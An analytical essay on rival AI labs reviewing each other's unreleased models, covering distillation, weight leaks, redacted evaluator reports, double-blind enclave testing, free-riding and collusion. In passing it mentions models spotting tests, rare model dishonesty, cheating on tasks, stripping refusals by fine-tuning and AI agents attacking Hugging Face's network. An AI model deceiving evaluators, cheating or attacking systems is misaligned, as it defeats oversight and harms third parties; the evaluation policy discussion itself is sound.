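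Withholding the probabilities therefore slows a copier down, but it also makes an honest reviewer's work harder. A reviewer can use them to calculate how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer, even one that would appear only once in a million attempts. Withholding raw reasoning involves the same tradeoff. Reviewers need the reasoning to tell whether a model has identified a prompt as a possible test, but it is also more useful than answers alone for training a copy.

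Thorough testing also looks a lot like collecting a model's answers to train a rival model. A reviewer needs about 1.5 million responses to have a good chance of seeing the rarest dishonesty that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview. Those responses have to come from varied, realistic work, which is also what a rival would want. When asked about copying, Musk said it would appear in the logs. The logs would show the 1.5 million requests, but not what the rival did with the answers afterwards.

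AI labs often complain about distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had done this with its models, and Anthropic accused several Chinese labs of it in early 2026. Those complaints concerned models already on public sale, which suggests that a pre-release review would add only modestly to the problem. Two weeks after the review starts, the rival could buy the outputs like any other customer. The exception is anything customers never get, such as the model's raw reasoning or a version with fewer refusals.

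Distillation can also harm the public, because a student model may acquire a dangerous skill without the teacher's safeguards. But distillation takes longer than copying a file, and the copy is usually imperfect.

### Weights and usable findings

A thief who copies the weights has the whole model. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy, read its logs or add filters, and the thief can remove most of its refusals with further training.

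A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send out in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 100 days, which would give the developer time to notice. The same limit would not stop distillation, since 1.5 million responses of five kilobytes each come to 7.5 gigabytes, less than one day's allowance.

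Two well-known older leaks of weights followed early or restricted sharing. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of its models. Neither model was dangerous by today's standards, but the cases suggest that a reviewer that can test a model without holding its weights should do so.

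Intruders can also use a model without copying it. The US government was concerned about reports that suspected Chinese hackers had accessed Mythos without authorization, according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). The Commerce Department later reviewed Anthropic's technology and lifted its export restrictions on Mythos and Fable. Such intruders lose access when the developer closes the account, but they keep any exploits they have already written.

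The harm from a leaked finding depends on how specific it is. If the finding is only that the model can take over a corporate network, attackers learn little that they wouldn't have guessed. They can immediately use a prompt that gets past all the model's refusals, although the developer of a hosted model can block it. A leaked flaw that the model discovered in someone else's software is worse, because the model's developer can't fix it.

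Suppose a reviewer gives the model a practice task, and the model finds the faulty caption code in ScanView, the invented hospital program. The reviewer now has a software vulnerability as well as a test result, and so does the developer if it reads the logs. Someone has to tell ScanView's vendor, and until there is a patch, the records of the review are as sensitive as the researcher's doctored image file. A capable model might find thousands of these flaws in two weeks. Repairing the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found will take years.

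### What reviewers may publish

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking significant control over publication. The companies feared that reviewers working on their premises would take secrets to rivals, and that the published findings could also reveal secrets.

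According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what outside reviewers published as of 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some reviewers had apparently changed (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before chose what to publish, and that it kept a right to approve reports only from newer firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that reviewers could disclose large cuts.

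Anthropic's reply was not quite true of every contract. A week later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Earlier terms gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact the review, but Anthropic did neither.

The newer terms are better. Under the arrangement it announced on 15 October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"). METR may publicly call a cut unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

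METR's study of AI research at Anthropic came out three weeks after that announcement. Its terms were broader and let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR responded to the redactions with a table describing, as far as it could, which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a House of Commons committee asked for the redacted material, Anthropic refused. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee's chair on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added.

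OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can have confidential information removed from their reports and ask them to delay publication. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

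Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) discloses a more serious limit. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so the rule would keep the public from seeing the kind of finding that has mattered most so far. The full report still goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it.

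Any competent programmer can check the technical details Project Zero publishes about a flaw, but a reader of a redacted AI review has to trust the reviewer. The right to complain about redactions helps, because a developer that cuts too much will look as if it is hiding something, though it doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. In those cases, even honest redaction removes evidence about the risk.

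### Governments with secrets of their own

Governments have reasons besides protecting the public to want early access to models. The US government has reportedly asked for its own agencies to test new models before UK AISI does. An ally that tests second may get only the last few days before release, when the developer will be reluctant to change anything. UK AISI reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, though the US request may not have been the reason.

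Reviewing a model first has intelligence value. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the American scheme covers, and the agency also spies on foreign networks. If a review shows that a model can break into a widely used system, the NSA may want to use that weakness before anyone repairs it. If it did, nothing would have leaked, but the system's vendor wouldn't know to write a patch.

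The rules of the American scheme are secret as well. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished its review framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

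It makes sense to hide the tests, because developers could train models to pass them or to score just below the threshold for review. But the government could publish its procedure without revealing any test questions. Developers would then know how long the government keeps a model, who may use it during that time and how to appeal. NIST publishes the rules of its encryption contests, which also concern national security. Keeping the procedure secret mainly disadvantages the companies that haven't seen it.

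### Chinese labs as reviewers

Musk's September plan included several leading Chinese companies. The security record gives a strong reason to be careful about including them. If a Chinese lab found a software flaw while testing an American model, Chinese law might require it to report the flaw to the government, whatever it had promised the developer. Microsoft restricted its early warnings because of the same kind of law. The American labs' complaints about distillation and the reports about Mythos would make them even more reluctant to allow this testing.

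The US government might not let Chinese labs test American models before release anyway. In July the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-source models, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. It would be odd to ban those models while letting their developers inspect American ones.

However, Chinese labs may have little left to steal. Two security evaluations found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). By August, Kimi K3 had reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download its weights (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Musk predicted that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 in the first quarter of 2027. Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long" (Tom's Hardware, *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival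 tells Elon Musk*, 2026).

Tang has an interest in sounding confident, and a review would expose the next American model rather than the last one. A leak could still save a rival some months, but it would matter less than when American labs were years ahead.

A better argument for including Chinese labs is that a scheme without them would miss the strongest open-weight models. Open-weight models need review before release more than any others, because their developers cannot switch them off afterward. Chinese labs also risk less by sharing these models early, since they plan to give the weights away within weeks.

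On balance, it seems worth asking Chinese labs to submit models and contribute tests, but not worth giving them American models' weights, raw reasoning or working exploits. They might well refuse such a lopsided offer. American labs could make it fairer by accepting the same limits when they test Chinese models, at least until those models are released.

### Keeping the weights and reading the logs

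Musk's plan assumes hosted access, which prevents a dishonest reviewer from taking a copy of the model and lets the developer cut off a stolen account. But this makes it harder for the reviewer to elicit the model's full capabilities unless the developer provides special tools. The reviewer also has to trust the developer that the model it is testing is the one that will be sold.

Hosted access to a finished model also doesn't let evaluators examine the company's procedures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on these procedures, including whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it uses a model. It adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

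Logs help a developer notice harvesting or a stolen account, provided someone reads them in time. They also show the developer every test. A rival lab with a new way to catch deception may not want to use it if the developer can copy it immediately, and might use well-known tests instead. The developer could promise that only its security staff will read the logs, but the rival could not easily check.

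### Small teams and neutral testers

Restricting access to a few named people reduces the number who could leak, just as a smaller group keeps an embargo better. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and METR has six at Anthropic. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance, screens them for conflicts of interest and requires them to work on OpenAI's devices. The labs and their reviewers have also discussed having lab employees watch the reviewers work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

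These precautions take time. Transluce announced its agreement on 13 November and expected access to start in early December, about three weeks later. That gap is longer than Musk's whole review window. Rival labs could vet one another's staff in advance, but they would have to repeat the process whenever somebody changed jobs.

Narrow access also keeps information from reviewers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that OpenAI's reviewers could not read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. If someone outside the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an employee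 with an embarrassing story would probably keep quiet. OpenAI told NPR that embedded reviews have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the reviewers.

A neutral tester doesn't build competing models, so it gains little from learning a release date or a training method. Labs also trust it with more access than they give competitors. For its pilot in early 2026, METR received access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. The four companies were not sharing such models with one another. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

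A tester trusted by every lab is a tempting target for attackers, as the shared vendor-sec server was. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. They might have done a good deal of harm with a key to four unreleased models. Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026), a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance.

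Using one neutral tester makes the testing less varied, because all the tests share that tester's blind spots. If the labs also bar the tester's staff from working at two companies at once, they lose some of the comparison between labs that makes a neutral tester useful.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Ordinarily, either the developer hands over its model's weights or the tester reveals its questions. Google DeepMind tried to protect both in an August 2026 pilot, in which the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the test questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

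The method relies on an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Broadly, it works like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the program that will run the test and on what it may send out.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement identifying the program inside the enclave, and each side checks it.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in its encrypted questions.
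4. The enclave decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and releases only the agreed results.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) describes two evaluations of a Google model. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, which produces benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own. Google saw neither the questions nor the model's responses. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried double-blind evaluation in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions.

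This would let a rival use its best test without revealing it through the logs. It could also let Chinese and American labs exchange tests while needing to trust each other much less. But the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google DeepMind had declared in July 2025 to be ready for large-scale use. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works for a much larger unreleased model on a two-week schedule. The enclaves also ran on Google's cloud, and a rival might reasonably prefer a third party's.

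If the developer can't see the questions or the answers, it can't tell whether the tester is harvesting outputs for distillation, so the program has to limit how much text the tester receives. This limit makes failures harder to study. A tester who sees only that the model passed 83 of 100 tasks can't read the 17 failed attempts to find out whether the model lacked the skill, refused or cheated.

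The enclave also doesn't hide the model's existence or control what happens to a dangerous result after it leaves. It suits tests that can be written in advance and marked by a computer. Elicitation usually requires a tester to read each failure before designing the next attempt, so if both sides must approve every change to the program, a tester might manage only a few attempts in two weeks.

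## Who would do the reviewing, and who would free-ride?

Even if a review leaked nothing, somebody would have to pay for it. Suppose that testing a new model properly costs 3 units and saves each of six labs 1 unit by preventing an accident that would have damaged them all. The review is worth doing because it saves the labs 6 units in total. But a lab that paid for it alone would lose 2 units, so each lab waits for another to pay and nobody tests the model.

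If all six labs split the cost, each pays 0.5 and gains 0.5 overall. A lab that drops out still gets its full unit of benefit without paying, while the other five pay 0.6 each. If a second lab leaves, the remaining four gain only 0.25 each, and if a third leaves, the last three break even. A lab therefore has a selfish reason to keep paying only if it thinks the review would collapse without it.

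A rival that reviews a model also learns about it. If that knowledge is worth 2.5 units to the rival, the net burden of the review is only 0.5 units, and the rival will be willing to do the whole job alone. That removes the free-riding, but the developer is in effect giving up secrets in exchange for the review, and the labs with the most to learn would be the most eager to do it.

### Total effort, weakest member, best member

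Hal Varian pointed out in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) that a system's safety may depend on everyone's total effort, the weakest member's effort, or the best member's effort.

When total effort counts, Varian's model predicts that the party with the most to gain does all the work. The earlier formula for missed capabilities helps to explain why. Let *X* be the total effort that labs put into testing a model, so that the chance of missing a danger is exp(−X). A miss costs a lab *v*, and a unit of effort costs 1. A lab that thinks only of itself keeps working as long as

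v × exp(−X) > 1

Suppose *v* is 4 for five of the labs and 8 for the sixth. The sixth lab stops when the chance of a miss has fallen to 12.5%. Another unit of effort would then save each of the others only 0.5, so they do nothing. If the labs acted together, they would count all their losses, 28 in total, and continue until the chance of a miss was about 3.6%.

| Safety depends on | Likely result | AI example |
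|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The lab with the most to lose does most of the work | Searching a model for jailbreaks, where every extra attempt helps a little |
| The weakest member | Everyone sinks towards the level of the least careful | Keeping a shared secret, or keeping dangerous open weights off the internet |
| The best member | One lab does the work and the others copy it | Inventing a better way to detect deception |

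Some risks fit more than one row. A search for dangerous capabilities usually benefits from total effort, but sometimes one reviewer has an idea everybody else missed, as happened with SIKE. Musk's plan would mainly improve the search of each model that labs submit. It would do much less about the weakest member, because testing five models carefully doesn't protect anyone from a sixth that nobody has checked.

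In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore used Varian's model to argue that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers. In the model, adding people makes a system safer when security depends on their total effort, but less safe when it depends on the weakest person. By the same reasoning, more reviewers would make the public safer, while more developers capable of building a dangerous model would make it less safe.

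### When rivals share what they know

In the early 2000s the US government encouraged companies to exchange security warnings through industry centres, and economists asked whether rivals would do so. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that sharing lets each firm spend less on security and can still leave all of them better protected.

Suppose two firms each want 12 units of protection, and half the value of one firm's work carries over to the other if they share it. Alone, each firm spends 12. If they share, each can spend 8 and get the other 4 from its rival. But whatever a firm passes on protects only the rival, so both are tempted to take information and give none. If both withhold information after cutting their budgets, each has 8 units of protection instead of the 12 it would have had without the agreement. Gordon and colleagues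 concluded that sharing needs some incentive beyond the firms' goodwill.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives more reason for hope. In its model, a firm that shares more also has reason to invest more in security. Sharing is worth more to large firms and to firms whose customers can easily switch to a competitor's product. The leading AI labs are large and sell very similar products, so by this model they should be good candidates for sharing.

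The main attraction of peer review, and also its main danger, is that one firm could delay another's product because of what it has learned. Neither model includes this possibility. The labs' behaviour looks like a cautious mixture of what the two models predict. They share warnings about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, which does them little harm, but they do not share their unreleased models.

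### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites, but for years hardly anyone paid to maintain it. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in released versions for two years. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get back up to about 64 kilobytes of adjacent data from the server's memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys.

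Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, about a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, had each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a Linux Foundation fund for neglected software. The fund soon paid for more work on OpenSSL.

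The financial incentive to free-ride does not fully explain the earlier neglect. Heartbleed cost some of those companies far more than a programmer's salary, so any one of them could sensibly have paid for the work alone. Most of them probably assumed that somebody else was checking the code, and AI labs could do the same. A developer that knows five rivals will test its model may do less testing itself, and each of the five may count on the other four.

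The rescue suggests that companies will pay into a common fund if the sum is small, a neutral body collects it and their competitors pledge at the same time, though it took an emergency to get them to pay.

### Why Google tests its competitors' products

Google alone pays for Project Zero, although much of the team's work improves other companies' software. Chris Evans, who founded the team, told Wired in 2014 that greater public confidence in the internet also helps Google, in an indirect way that is hard to measure. Google also had a more direct reason, since hackers had broken into its network in 2009 through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

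This is Varian's best-member case, in which a company gains enough to pay for all the work itself and does not much mind who else benefits. A large AI lab might have similar reasons to test a rival's model. That model could attack the lab's network, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or a disaster at one lab could bring harsh regulation for every lab.

Project Zero can usually buy or download the product it wants to test, so it doesn't need the vendor's permission, and the vendor can't narrow the test by withholding access. A lab that wanted to test a competitor's unreleased model would need that competitor's cooperation even to begin.

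### Early notice in return for work

Openwall runs the private lists where Linux distributors learn of embargoed flaws, and it requires members to contribute in return for the early warnings. To join, a distributor needs a record of fixing flaws promptly. Members then share the lists' work, such as checking new reports against the rules, objecting when somebody asks for too long an embargo, looking for related flaws and compiling statistics on how long embargoes last. For many of these jobs, one distributor has main responsibility and another is the backup.

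Openwall can insist on this because it can withhold something its members want from anyone who doesn't help. An AI scheme could similarly reserve its private tests, or early warnings about new kinds of attack, for labs that do their share of reviewing. It could not withhold the main benefit, since a lab that does no reviewing is equally protected when the others prevent a disaster. The most tempting reward for reviewers would be an early look at their rivals' models, but that is the reward developers would least like to offer.

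Clubs like this also leave some organisations out. The Sydney Morning Herald's timeline of Heartbleed shows that Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many other websites, had patched their systems before the announcement, while Yahoo and Amazon's cloud business learned of the bug when everyone else did. With Meltdown, large cloud companies had months of warning, but the FreeBSD project, which maintains a smaller operating system, was told only in late December 2017, days before the news broke. Organisers can reasonably argue that warning the largest companies protects the most people, but it still puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage, and existing members have little reason to object.

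### Whether to join

An AI lab that joins Musk's scheme accepts a delay before each launch, shows rivals its model and agrees to test theirs. It may gain more than it loses if the other labs join too, but otherwise it has put itself at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same problem with slowing AI development in general. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow it and acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

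Joining could also increase a lab's legal liability. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Musk on a lab that releases a model after a rival's warning: "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that voluntary testing is therefore unstable, because the first lab to join acquires a written record of known risks and the labs that stay out avoid one. In this account, only a compulsory scheme would last.

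*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Those evaluators create records that a court could ask for, but both companies evidently thought that being seen to accept scrutiny was worth the risk. Neither was offering the access to a competitor, though.

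A lab that does little testing of its own would gain the most from joining, since five rivals would test its models for it. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and an Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wondered publicly what evaluations it had run and "whether they were done properly" (Fortune, 2025). Before agreeing to test a new member's models, a lab with a large safety team might reasonably ask how much testing that member had already done.

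### How much to spend on a rival's model

Suppose six labs take part and each releases a model every 49 days, the median gap in early 2026. Each lab then has about 37 rival models a year to review. With a two-week window, it will usually have one or two reviews in progress, and with a 30-day window about three.

The computing bill looks affordable for a leading lab. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a search for jailbreaks as large as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 costs $2.1 million, so 37 such searches a year would cost about $78 million. Researchers are harder to spare. Someone who can design a new test for deception is valuable for work on the lab's own next model, and a manager would have to decide 37 times a year whether to lend such a person to a competitor for two weeks.

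A lab reviewing a rival's model can save money by running the shared test suite, writing a short report and keeping its best people on its own work. Its report would look much like that of a lab that searched hard and found nothing. The developer could see from its logs that the reviewer had sent only a few routine prompts, but it might not complain, because a cursory review is unlikely to delay its launch.

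### False alarms and silence

Companies have used safety reviews against competitors before. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that shut off a boiler when its water runs low. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the engineering committee that interpreted the boiler-safety code. He and the chairman helped draft an inquiry to their own committee, and the chairman wrote a reply suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society, the committee's parent body, liable for its volunteers' actions.

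An AI lab reviewing a rival's model could usually delay its launch without lying outright. The lab's staff could choose the most alarming of several plausible interpretations of a test, or ask for another two weeks to be sure. If the rival's launch threatened the lab's own, the lab would gain financially from the delay even if everyone requesting it was sincere.

Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous capability, and a reviewer objects to 90% of those. If it also objects to 5% of the safe ones, its objections are right 82% of the time. If commercial rivalry leads it to object to 30% of the safe ones, that falls to 43%. These rates are invented, but they suggest how quickly self-interested objections can make all warnings less useful, including the honest ones.

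Two labs could also agree, perhaps tacitly, to go easy on each other when each has a launch coming up and knows something awkward about the other's model. In the earlier example of a two-week review, a report of no findings lowered the estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 13%. If the reviewer hides half of what it finds, the same report should lower it only to about 16%. A developer would at least dispute a false alarm, but both companies benefit from silence, and the public has no way of noticing it.

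The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic is mildly encouraging because each company seems to have generally reported the other's faults fairly, although no release date depended on the results. The companies hoped to learn about problems that their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025).

### Whether to stop when a rival objects

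A developer weighing an objection to a model's release bears only part of the risk, as a software vendor does when it delays a patch. Suppose a two-week delay costs the developer $100 million, and releasing a dangerous model would do $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The developer gains from waiting only if the objection is at least 50% likely to be right, while society as a whole gains if that likelihood is at least 5%.

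With those numbers, a developer would listen to the impartial reviewer from the last example, whose objections are right 82% of the time, and ignore the self-interested rival, whose objections are right 43% of the time. Musk's point about liability could change that. If a written warning meant that the developer paid for half the harm instead of a tenth, the developer would stop whenever the objection was at least 10% likely to be right.

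Liability would therefore give developers some reason to heed a rival's warning, even though the rival has no veto. Rivals would also gain more from false alarms, since a weak objection could stop a launch. Lawyers worried about written warnings may ask reviewers to deliver them by phone, or may add confidentiality terms that keep the warnings secret.

### Can competitors keep each other honest?

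Musk bases his case on the fair complaint that labs now largely judge their own models. At the All-In Summit he said that under his plan "you would at least have competitors grading your homework" (Abdullahi). Rivals have the expertise to review the models, and unlike a friendly consultant, they have no wish to please the developer.

The labs would also review each other's models repeatedly. Suppose a lab gives up 2 units of value to do a careful, honest review, and the lab whose model it tests gains 3. Two labs that review each other's models then each gain 1 unit per round. A lab that skimps while the other does careful work gains 3 in that round, but if the other lab notices and ends the arrangement, the lab that skimped loses the 1 unit it would have gained in each later round.

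If each lab values the next round at 90% of the present one, the whole arrangement is worth 10 units, and skimping is no longer worthwhile once the other lab detects it more than about 22% of the time. If each lab values the next round at only 70%, the other lab would have to detect skimping about 86% of the time. Frequent releases help because the next round is always close. A lab has less reason to protect the arrangement if it expects to pull decisively ahead within a year or is about to sell shares to the public.

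Repeated dealings make honest reviewing easier to sustain, but they also make it easier for labs to keep quiet about each other's problems. Both effects arise because two labs that will need each other's goodwill every seven weeks can punish each other for frank reports as easily as for careless ones.

Using several reviewers makes collusion harder, because one lab that refuses to stay silent can expose the others, but it also gives more companies the chance to obstruct. If five rivals each independently raise a false alarm about one safe model in ten, and a single objection can hold up a launch, they will delay 41% of safe models. Requiring two objections reduces that to 8%, but it also makes the review more likely to miss a dangerous capability. With the earlier illustrative values for a two-week search and unrelated blind spots, at least one of five honest reviewers would find a dangerous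 capability 94% of the time, and at least two would find it 70% of the time.

Publishing tests is probably the best protection against false alarms. If a lab says that a rival's model can take over a simulated company network, and publishes the test, anyone can repeat it after the model's release. Other labs will remember an objection that nobody could reproduce. Publication is less useful for checking reviewers who report nothing, because that requires repeating their search, not just rerunning a test. It also can't settle disputes over evidence that only the reviewers saw, such as the model's raw reasoning, or over tests that would help an attacker if published.

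Musk's claim seems most plausible for skills with a clear pass mark, when several labs run the tests and publish their results soon afterwards. It is weakest for subtle misbehaviour, where reviewers have to use judgement and may have good commercial reasons to favour a particular verdict. Competitors will watch each other, but what they report depends on what they stand to gain.

### Labs that don't wait

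While six labs hold their models back for two weeks of review, a seventh can launch its own. It faces no competition from their newest models during that time, and it still benefits if their reviews prevent accidents. The six might tolerate this from a small company, but not from one that was taking their customers.

The damage depends on how far behind the outsider is. A two-week delay won't let it overtake the leaders if its best model trails theirs by six months. If it trails by only a week, the members lose their lead, and the public gains little because attackers can use the outsider's model instead. Open-weight developers matter most. No agreement among American companies would have delayed the release of China's Kimi K3, for example.

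Before the White House finished its framework in August, OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied to make lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) comply with its rules too, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*. This is sensible if safety depends on the weakest member, but it would also burden their competitors. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each motive counted.

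Compulsory rules also affect competition. Ehsan notes that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of testing more easily than small ones, and that two dominant labs certifying each other might keep newcomers out without making anyone much safer. The Heartbleed warnings suggest this can happen without bad intent, because the companies involved naturally think first of companies like themselves.

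### What rivals may lawfully agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn a bare agreement between competitors to produce less, without considering its benefits. They are more tolerant of joint technical standards, whose benefits they weigh against the harm to competition. Courts could treat peer review either way. Swapping test results looks like setting a standard, but a promise to hold back any model that a rival objects to gives competitors a say in one another's launch dates.

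A safety motive may not be enough to justify an agreement that limits competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane confirmed OpenAI's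 work with its rivals had already begun.

The plaintiffs treat this sequence as an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, and Amodei's question about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not allege that the safety fears are false. Their claims are only allegations, and an agreement to slow down differs from an agreement to test. Still, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage public discussion of either, which would make peer review harder to organise openly.

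A lab can always delay its own model. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if they think the situation is so dire. The legally safest design is therefore probably for rivals to report what they find and for each developer to decide alone whether to delay, but this design also gives a rival's objection the least force.

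*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that a company can adopt embedded evaluators by itself, but that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Security companies received some reassurance in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That reassurance may not cover information about unreleased models, which could reveal a competitor's launch plans in a way that threat information rarely does.

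### What the labs had agreed to by December 2026

Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a formal agreement to test each other's models, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The proposed contract would have been legally binding and would not have covered unreleased models. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data, according to a Chinese summary, Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("OpenAI and Anthropic in talks to stress-test each other").

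The companies abandoned even this for reasons that have not become public, according to the coverage Ehsan cites. They may have been concerned about trade secrets or liability, or their staff or priorities may have changed. The terms directly addressed the fear of distillation but weakened the testing somewhat, since a reviewer who can't keep the transcripts can't go back to them when a new problem appears.

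Musk's more ambitious plan has won praise but apparently no commitments. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", Ehsan reports. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, so it would benefit if the two companies caught each other's mistakes. In an interview for *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman said coordination would mean telling third parties how capable the companies' models are, which is far less than giving them the models.

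| Company | Response to rivals testing its unreleased models | Other outside review |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Musk proposed it and named xAI as a participant | Signed the White House accord, which covers audits |
| OpenAI | No public commitment | Government testing; four embedded assessors |
| Anthropic | No public commitment | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Google DeepMind | No public commitment; Hassabis preferred testers who are not rivals | Government testing; a double-blind pilot |
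| Meta | No known response | METR's pilot in early 2026 |
| Microsoft | Praise from its AI chief, but no commitment | An agreement on government testing |
| Chinese labs | No known response | None known |

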